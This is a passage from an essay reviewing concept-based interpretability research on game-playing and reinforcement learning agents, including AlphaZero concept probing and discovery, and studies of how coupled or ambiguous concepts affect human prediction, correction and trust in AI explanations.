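In their 2021 preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw input and to the untrained network, because a probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to compute from the board. For many concepts, accuracy was low in both cases. Accuracy on the network stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. Probes on the trained network could predict whether the player was in check or could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent threatened checkmate on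 the next move. After ten layers, probes explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score of a position. A second training run gave similar results, so these findings don't depend on one random seed.

Other concepts were hard to find. Probes did poorly on the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few concepts scored near zero throughout. Concepts about pawns were overrepresented among the failures. This may be partly due to the method, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe limited to a few activations may not be able to capture them all.

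Stockfish's measures of threats and material also became harder to predict from later layers as AlphaZero improved. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information and then discard it, or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Its evaluation of threats and material may also differ from Stockfish's. So a failed probe doesn't show that the network lacks a concept.

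A probe's errors can show what it has found. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the predicted score differed most from Stockfish's. In 12 of them, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange, but AlphaZero's network does. "Stockfish's score" therefore described the probe's output well in most positions but was misleading in a recognizable group of exceptions.

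Even an accurate probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept. Interventions would help tell the two apart, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen shields its own king from attack, moving the queen to safety also exposes the king to check.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Their probes recovered human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from early layers but only 50–65% from deeper ones, and they call the deeper representations "alien". The deeper layers could contain clear concepts that people lack, but they could also contain units that mix several familiar concepts, or familiar concepts in a form that the probes don't detect.

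### Searching for concepts that people lack

Probing starts from a human concept, so it can't discover a new one. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by looking for directions in AlphaZero's activations that help explain its plans.

They began with AlphaZero's tree search. From a given position, the search examines many possible sequences of moves and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues compared this sequence with others that the search had rated lower, and left out pairs with nearly equal ratings, where the preference might be arbitrary. They then looked for a vector v that gave the chosen sequence a higher value at each step:

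minimize Σ|vᵢ| subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected sequences. The researchers reversed the inequality to find concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

One comparison leaves many candidates. Suppose one neuron tracks the activity of White's pieces and another the safety of White's king. The chosen sequence leads to values of 3 and 3, and the rejected one to 1 and 1. Activity, safety or any blend of the two would explain the preference. Now add a second rejected sequence with an activity of 4 and a safety of 1. If v must favour the chosen sequence by at least 1 each time, the smallest solution is (0, 0.5), which depends on safety alone. (Some such margin is necessary, because a vector of zeros satisfies the plain inequalities.)

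Schut and colleagues used several rejected sequences, starting at different points in the plan, partly to make vectors with mixed meanings less likely. This works only if some rejected sequence separates the factors.

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* next tested whether each vector was teachable. It collected positions, called prototypes, in which the vector satisfied the same kind of inequalities, and used some of them to train another network that hadn't learned the concept. It kept the vector if this training helped the network play other positions of the same type. This is close to the test for clarity described above, with a network in place of a person. The test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Evidently, most directions that fit AlphaZero's preferences in one position didn't teach the network anything that helped it in others.

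The vectors that passed could still be coupled, because a network can learn to respond to two unrelated patterns if the training examples include enough of both. Passing shows that the prototypes share something useful, but they may share more than one thing.

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and compared how many dimensions each set of activations spanned, which is a rough proxy for the number of concepts in the games. AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions in two late layers, although the raw positions in its games spanned fewer. The researchers therefore searched those two layers and kept only vectors with information specific to AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

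A concept is "novel" here if it is missing from the AlphaZero network's representations of a sample of human games. Players may still have had the idea. A grandmaster might understand a plan but rarely get a chance to use it, or might reject it as too slow.

In one prototype of such a concept, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

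### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. Each player first attempted a set of puzzles made from the prototypes without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The table shows the scores in the preprint.

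| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and they can't have done so by remembering the answers, because the second set of puzzles was new. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

The numbers are small, however. The percentages would fit 12 puzzles per set for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. If teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one out of 16 such studies.

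The study also had no control group. The players may have improved because they had practiced this kind of puzzle or because the second set was easier. They may also have learned a general habit, such as looking for a quiet move when an attack seems obvious. To separate these explanations, a second group could study the same number of AlphaZero's solutions from unrelated positions. If that group improved as much, the specific concepts would explain little of the first group's improvement.

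The scores measure only whether players chose the correct moves. Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, and players could answer correctly without putting the concept into words. The study therefore provides some evidence that experts can learn to apply an unnamed concept, but weaker evidence that they learned the concept the vector represents.

The concepts were partly familiar to the players. Three of the four each solved between a quarter and two-fifths of the puzzles before seeing any solutions. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. That makes them easier to teach than concepts with no familiar parts, and these players were among the people best able to learn them. How well amateurs would learn them is an open question.

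### Shared symbols or a larger vocabulary?

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that whatever an agent uses internally, its communication with humans should be structured for their benefit, in symbols that already mean something to them. They see little reason to expect a system's own abstractions to match human ones, and think that requiring people to learn those abstractions would be a poor way to design our future. They also think that exchanging raw images or videos instead would impose an "intolerably high cognitive load".

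Their group built a system that works this way. A user supplies a list of concepts, with examples of each, and asks why the agent didn't follow the plan she expected. The system runs samples through the agent's model of the task and searches for an explanation that uses her concepts, such as a condition that her plan fails to meet. In the key-and-door game, the explanation might be that the agent can't walk through the door because it isn't open. If the system can't find an explanation using the concepts on the list, it treats the list as incomplete.

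Schut and colleagues want people to extend their vocabulary. They write M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge, and complain that most research has tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap between the two. They are interested in the part of M outside H, because it contains what people could learn from a stronger system. They argue that studying a machine only through existing human concepts biases what people can discover.

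These positions mostly concern different uses. Kambhampati and colleagues have in mind a user who wants to instruct an agent or find out why it did something, and who shouldn't have to learn the agent's concepts first. Schut and colleagues have in mind experts who want to get better at something the machine already does well. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow for this second use. They accept that the human vocabulary may not be enough to explain a superhuman system, propose that such systems teach people new concepts using methods from tutoring software, and cite the AlphaZero probing work as a first step.

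The review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. Only 52% judged correctly from heat maps, but participants were almost always right when they saw scores for how much each of the two concepts mattered. This supports using familiar concepts for quick judgements, although the designers had made sure that the correct answer was one of two ideas everyone understood.

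The two views conflict when an agent's reason doesn't fit the existing vocabulary. Kambhampati and colleagues would have the system approximate its reason in the user's symbols and work with her to add missing ones. Schut and colleagues think that what the approximation leaves out may be the most valuable part. For example, "White improves the position of its pieces" accurately describes the queen's retreat in shared words, but a player who learned only that would probably still capture with the rook.

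Which approach is better may therefore depend on how much the shared words leave out. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for this:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best predictor that sees only the concept values is right 80% of the time, the score is 0.75. Leaving out a single concept can lower the score from 1 to 0. In one of their examples, the model's answer depends on whether an odd number of yes/no features are true, and each feature is a fair coin toss. Someone who knows all the features can always predict the answer, but someone who knows all except one can only guess.

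A low score shows that the shared vocabulary is missing something, but doesn't show what. The score could be just as low for a clear idea that people haven't learned yet as for a mix of unrelated features.

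## What do coupled or ambiguous concepts do to explanations and trust?

Readers of a concept-based explanation rely on the names of the units, and a wrong name can go unnoticed as long as the agent stays in familiar situations. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door game has a Unit C that is on when the agent holds the key or the door is open. The agent fetches the key when Unit C is off and goes to the door when Unit C is on. The unit is coupled, but in ordinary play it is on exactly when the agent holds the key, so an analyst names it "has key".

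| Situation | Unit C | Explanation under the name "has key" | Is it right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no key, door shut | off | the agent has no key, so it fetches one | yes |
| key, door shut | on | the agent has the key, so it goes to the door | yes |
| key, door open | on | the agent has the key, so it goes to the door | yes |
| no key, door open (new) | on | the agent has the key, so it goes to the door | no |

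In the last row, another player has left the door open. The agent acts sensibly, but the explanation refers to a key that the agent doesn't have. A reader who can see that the agent has no key would also mispredict its next move, because the name implies that it will fetch the key first. "Can get through the door" describes Unit C correctly in all four rows, but "has key" fits the first three equally well.

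The mistake of naming unit A "has key" is easier to notice, because the unit switches off in a familiar situation, as soon as the door opens.

An ambiguous unit supports more than one explanation of the same behavior. Suppose another agent walks through the door whenever Unit B is on. The two readings of the unit, "door open" and "holds the key and door open", fit every past game equally well. But if the door is open and the agent has no key, it should walk through under the first reading and not under the second, so an analyst who reports only one reading is guessing. The labels on the StarCraft slots carry a similar risk.

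### Faithful, understandable or predictive

The explanations in these examples can be judged by whether they are faithful to what drives the agent's choice, whether a person can understand them, and whether they help a person predict the agent's next action. "Unit C is on, so the agent goes to the door" is faithful, and anyone who can see the unit's value can use it to predict the action. But someone who doesn't know what Unit C stands for can't understand it. "The agent has the key, so it goes to the door" is easy to understand and helps a person predict familiar actions, but it isn't faithful. Someone who has watched a few games can predict those actions without an explanation, by remembering that the agent always fetches the key first.

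An experiment on image classifiers shows how far these standards can diverge. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, studied networks that classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are parts of training images. Like a concept's name, a prototype shows a person what a unit is supposed to detect. Online workers judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of the animal or car. They also judged whether the part of a new photograph that the network had matched to the prototype showed the same thing. Finally, they saw the network's ten strongest matches for a photograph and guessed how the network had classified it.

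| Classifier | Prototypes judged clear | Matches judged similar | Answers predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |

TesNet's prototypes were nearly always clear, but fewer than half of its matches looked right to people. Someone who saw only the prototype would probably misunderstand what the unit responds to. People predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's answers even though they rejected most of its matches. They may have done this without understanding the prototypes, because each match came with a class number and a confidence score, so they could add up the scores for each class.

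The prediction scores cover only photographs for which the ten strongest matches were enough to reproduce the network's answer. Ten matches were enough for just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird photographs. In most cases, an explanation short enough to read would have left out matches that mattered to the decision.

The way researchers display a unit can also make it look clearer than it is. In earlier work, researchers often drew a rectangle around the region that activated a prototype. Davoodi and colleagues found that the rectangle sometimes included part of the bird when the activation was in the background, so they outlined the activated region instead.

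### Following a tree without knowing what it means

One can also predict a reinforcement learning agent's actions without understanding the agent. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. A network reduces the screen to 16 numbers, called features, and a decision tree learns to imitate the agent from them. Nobody has named the features or established what they stand for.

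In one worked example, feature 13 has the value 6.81, which is above the tree's first threshold of 0.81. Features 7 and 11 are both below their thresholds, so the tree arrives at action 7. The agent took action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that reach this branch. Qian and colleagues also had a language model turn such paths into sentences. According to the sentence for this path, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above its threshold and features 7 and 11 are below theirs. This reads like an explanation, but a player would learn nothing from it about ghosts or pellets.

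Fifty people then received game states and the tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The task measures whether people can follow a series of comparisons. The correct answers would be the same, and no harder to find, even if feature 13 turned out to mix ghosts, pellets and walls. The published tree also checks feature 13 first, but the published questions give no value for it, so it isn't clear how participants were meant to reach their answers.

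The trust ratings are also hard to interpret because the study, as reported, had no comparison group. The method section describes comparing clips of the original agent with clips of its simplified version, but participants rated only the tree. The ratings therefore can't show whether seeing the tree changed anyone's trust. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but this design can't establish that. They acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning and plan to use vision-language models to assign it.

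The same work shows that counting matching actions is a crude test of faithfulness. In LunarLander, a decision tree chose the same action as one of the agents in 78% of states but earned 46% of that agent's return. A logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the features, agreed with the same agent in 73% of states and earned 198% of its return. A few disagreements at critical moments can matter more than many harmless ones. Even perfect agreement would not show that the tree chooses actions for the same reasons as the agent. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents pressed the same button in every recorded state, so a tree with a single branch imitated it perfectly without explaining why it chose that button.

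### Explanations that teach the game

Some explanations help people without describing the agent's reasons. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) wrote rules for concepts that matter in two games. In Connect 4, where two players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row, the concepts include blocking the opponent's win and controlling the centre. A trained model then matches each move to a sentence that explains it using these concepts.

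Das and colleagues had participants play three scored games, watch a skilled agent with or without explanations, and play three more, then measured how much each person's score improved. For Connect 4, they divided 75 people among five conditions. Those who received the concept explanations improved more than those who received no information, only the agent's move, or the move with its estimated value. They improved about as much as people whose explanations came directly from the experts' rules, even though the model retrieved the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time.

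LunarLander was harder to explain because the agent acts many times a second and several concepts apply to almost every action. For example, reducing speed is a reason for nearly everything the agent does until it lands. The 105 participants in this game were divided among seven conditions. Those given the full list of concepts for each action did worse than those given a shorter version that kept only the most urgent concepts and grouped repeated actions. People given the shorter version also did better than those given no explanation, only the action, or the action with its value. So even correct and clearly named concepts can fail to help if there are too many.

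These gains don't show that people understood the agent. The model that picks the explanation receives the positions before and after the move, but not the agent's internal units, so two agents that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation. A coupled unit inside the agent would never show up in the explanations, because their concepts come from the designers' rules. The explanations may therefore be excellent coaching without faithfully describing how the agent chose its move. With about 15 people in each condition, the study is also too small to give a good estimate of how large the benefit is.

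### Foreseeing a crash

A person supervising an agent needs to know when it will fail. Some researchers have tried to convey this with example situations instead of named concepts. A prototype-wrapper network stores one or more examples for each action, such as a picture of a road on which the car should turn left, and chooses an action based on how similar the current situation is to those examples. Vamshi and Yang (2026) report in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that Kenny and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with examples chosen by people, and that these examples helped users predict the agent's successes and failures.

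Vamshi and Yang choose the examples automatically. A small network learns to place situations with the same main action close together. For each action, the method then picks the recorded situation nearest to a learned reference point. In CarRacing, a driving game, the resulting agent scored 220.9 on average, about the same as the version with human-chosen examples (220.7) and the original agent (219.6).

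To test whether the examples help people, the researchers recruited two groups of 25. One group saw the examples. The other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated 20 scenes from 1 to 5 on whether the car would drive safely. The car drove safely in ten scenes, which came from the ordinary game, and failed in the other ten, which had new types of road and red obstacles.

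The two groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly. In the new scenes, the group without examples tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the ratings of the group with examples were closer to what happened. The examples didn't increase people's overall confidence in the car. If they had, the ratings for the new scenes would have been less accurate.

But every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so a participant who rated any strange-looking scene as dangerous would have been right every time without knowing anything about the agent's concepts. The examples may have helped just by showing what normal roads look like, which made the new scenes stand out. That would still be useful to a supervisor. To test whether people understood the agent, the study would also need unfamiliar scenes that the car handles well and familiar ones in which it crashes. The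 comparison group's instructions may also have affected their ratings, since hearing about millions of simulations could make people expect a competent driver.

Participants separately rated how well each example represented its action. The automatic and human-chosen examples got similar ratings for acceleration, and people slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. These ratings measure whether a picture looks right to a person. The researchers didn't test whether human-chosen examples would have led to better predictions.

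A single example can also be ambiguous in the same way as a learned concept. A picture of the car entering a left bend fits "the road turns left", "the car is close to the right edge" and "the car is going slowly". This method gives only one example for each action, so the viewer has to guess which of these matters. A second picture that shared just one of these properties would narrow the choice.

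### Trust that people report and trust that is warranted

Questionnaires measure reported trust, which is how reliable people say a system is. Warranted reliance is a matter of behaviour: people accept the system's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one, so

accuracy = r · p + (1 − r) · q

Here r is the share of cases in which the system is right, p is the share of its right answers that people accept, and q is the share of its wrong answers that they reject. Suppose r is 0.8 and an explanation makes people trust everything the system proposes a little more. They might accept 95% of its right answers instead of 85%, but reject only 15% of its wrong answers instead of 55%. Reported trust would rise, but their accuracy would stay at 79% and they would catch far fewer of the system's mistakes.

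*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both kinds of trust. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items. A concept bottleneck with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the sparrows, was right on eight of the ten. The table shows how often people answered correctly with different kinds of support.

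| What people received | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no support | 76% | 73% |
| the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| the answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| the answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Someone who always accepted the model's answer would score 80%, so the gains from the concepts look modest. For the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and there was no clear difference among the three. For the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did clearly better than people without support, and neither was clearly better than the group that saw only the model's answer.

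When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer, a difference hidden in the averages. Judging from the overall scores, both groups accepted roughly 87% of the model's right answers. Seeing the concepts thus seems to have helped people reject wrong answers without making them suspicious of right ones. Reported trust didn't differ clearly between the groups, so this improvement wouldn't have been visible from a questionnaire alone.

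Changing the concepts helped with the sparrows but not with the emails. With the sparrows, people were right in 88% of the cases where they changed a concept and 79% of the cases where they didn't. With the emails, they were right in 82% and 83% of cases, respectively. In both tasks, people mostly used this option as intended. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones for the sparrows, and 22% and 9% for the emails.

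About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the interactive group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, clearly better than with the answer alone. Those who did change concepts may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding the same kind of people didn't improve the email results.

These active users also gave the model lower ratings on one of the eight statements in the trust questionnaire, that the system can do the task better than a novice. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median rating was 4 for the sparrows, compared with 5 for people who saw only the answer. For the emails, it was 3.5 compared with 4. This is weak evidence that using concepts lowers trust, because it comes from a single statement and the difference appeared only after the researchers excluded people who changed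 nothing. But it does show why reported trust is a poor measure of success, since the people who did best on the sparrows gave the model less credit than those who saw only its answer.

In the sparrow task, people who could change concepts were more confident in their own answers than people without support (median 4 versus 3 out of 6). In the email task, confidence hardly differed between groups.

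An earlier experiment by Furby and colleagues (2025) came closer to reinforcement learning by using the card game Blackjack. According to Bogani and colleagues, it found some evidence that people did better when they could change a model's concepts, especially when the model was often wrong. However, each condition had only 13 people, and they had to adjust yes/no concepts with sliders, which may have confused them.

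### The names on the email concepts

The email experiment also shows how easily a concept's name can stop matching what its unit learned. One unit learned from emails labelled for "curiosity", but the researchers renamed it "update notification" for participants, thinking people would find that clearer. Similarly, they renamed a unit trained on "neutral" to "operational tone".

The dataset had separate labels for emails that try to frighten the reader and emails that appeal to authority. The two labels almost always occurred together, so the researchers merged them by hand into one concept, "problem alert". Training can do the same to any two factors that rarely occur apart. A person who reads "problem alert" can't tell whether the model detected an attempt to frighten or an appeal to authority. An email that appealed to authority without frightening anyone would be difficult to interpret.

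Another unit was supposed to detect requests to open an attachment. It detected only 7% of the test emails with this label. The whole model still classified 92.3% of the test emails correctly, so it evidently could do well without this unit. A participant who relied on the attachment concept would have been misled much more often than the model's overall accuracy suggests.

The interface also showed each concept only as a blue or grey box, but the model's answer depended on how strongly it had detected each one. The instructions warned participants that the same combination of boxes could lead to different answers. This resembles the leakage described earlier, although here the strength might only express the model's certainty about the concept. Still, someone who reads only the boxes can't fully reconstruct why the model chose its answer.

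Vague names may partly explain why changing concepts helped with sparrows and not with emails. Two of the researchers independently labelled the items using the definitions that participants had read, and before discussing their disagreements they agreed on 90% of the labels for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails. When two people can't agree whether an email has an "operational tone", correcting the model's prediction is partly a matter of taste. But participants also had more to gain from help with the sparrows, because most people know what a suspicious email looks like and few can tell sparrows apart.

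### Does coupling itself lower trust?

None of these experiments changed only how coupled an agent's concepts were and then measured trust. The table shows what each one compared.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Did people report their trust? | Did people have to notice or foresee errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davoodi and colleagues | the classifier | no | no |
| Das and colleagues | the type of explanation | no | no |
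| Qian and colleagues | nothing | yes | no |
| Vamshi and Yang | examples or no explanation | no | yes |
| Bogani and colleagues | the amount of support | yes | yes |

The link from coupled concepts to lower trust is therefore an inference. Some evidence for it comes from TesNet, the classifier whose prototypes people found clearest. Its designers wanted to separate concepts that ProtoPNet might mix, so they required the concepts within each class to point in independent directions. People judged 95% of TesNet's prototypes clear, compared with 66% of ProtoPNet's. But the two networks also differ in other ways, and Davoodi and colleagues didn't measure how coupled either network's units were. TesNet's answers were also no easier to predict.

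Bogani and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis of the sparrow task. For cases in which the model's answer was right, they counted how many of its displayed concepts were wrong, which was never more than two. Each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of people accepting the right answer by 0.72 if they couldn't change the concepts and by 1.21 if they could. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but neither figure was clearly different from 1 (no effect). The analysis suggests that visible mistakes in the concepts might lead people to reject good decisions unless they can correct the mistakes.

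A coupled unit with a simple name will often look like such a mistake. When Unit A, labelled "has key", switches off at an open door, people may distrust an agent that is playing perfectly. Letting them correct the unit might not help, because the policy uses it for its real meaning. If someone switched Unit A on to show that the agent has the key, the agent would try to unlock a door that is already open. The defending robots in the game of tag also sometimes did worse after partial corrections, although chance may explain those drops.

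Unit C would have the opposite effect. Its name matches everything a person sees in familiar situations, so trust could grow with every game and be highest just before the name stops matching what the unit does. The same is true of an ambiguous unit that was given the wrong label. So coupling could cause too little trust or too much, depending on whether the mismatch shows up in ordinary play. A study that measured average trust might find no effect because the excess trust in some cases cancelled out the missing trust in others.

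The key-and-door game could be used to test this. Its 24 codes all lead to the same actions, so researchers could build two agents that play identically. The first would have units for "holds the key" and "door open", and the second would have Unit A in place of the "holds the key" unit. One group of people would watch the first agent and another would watch the second, with the same short names on both displays. A third group would watch the second agent with Unit A described in full, as "holds the key and door shut". Everyone would predict the agent's next action, including in situations that don't come up in ordinary play, decide when to step in, and rate their trust. If the third group did as well as the first, the short name would be causing the harm, and a better description would be enough to fix it. If the third group still did worse, people would need simpler units.
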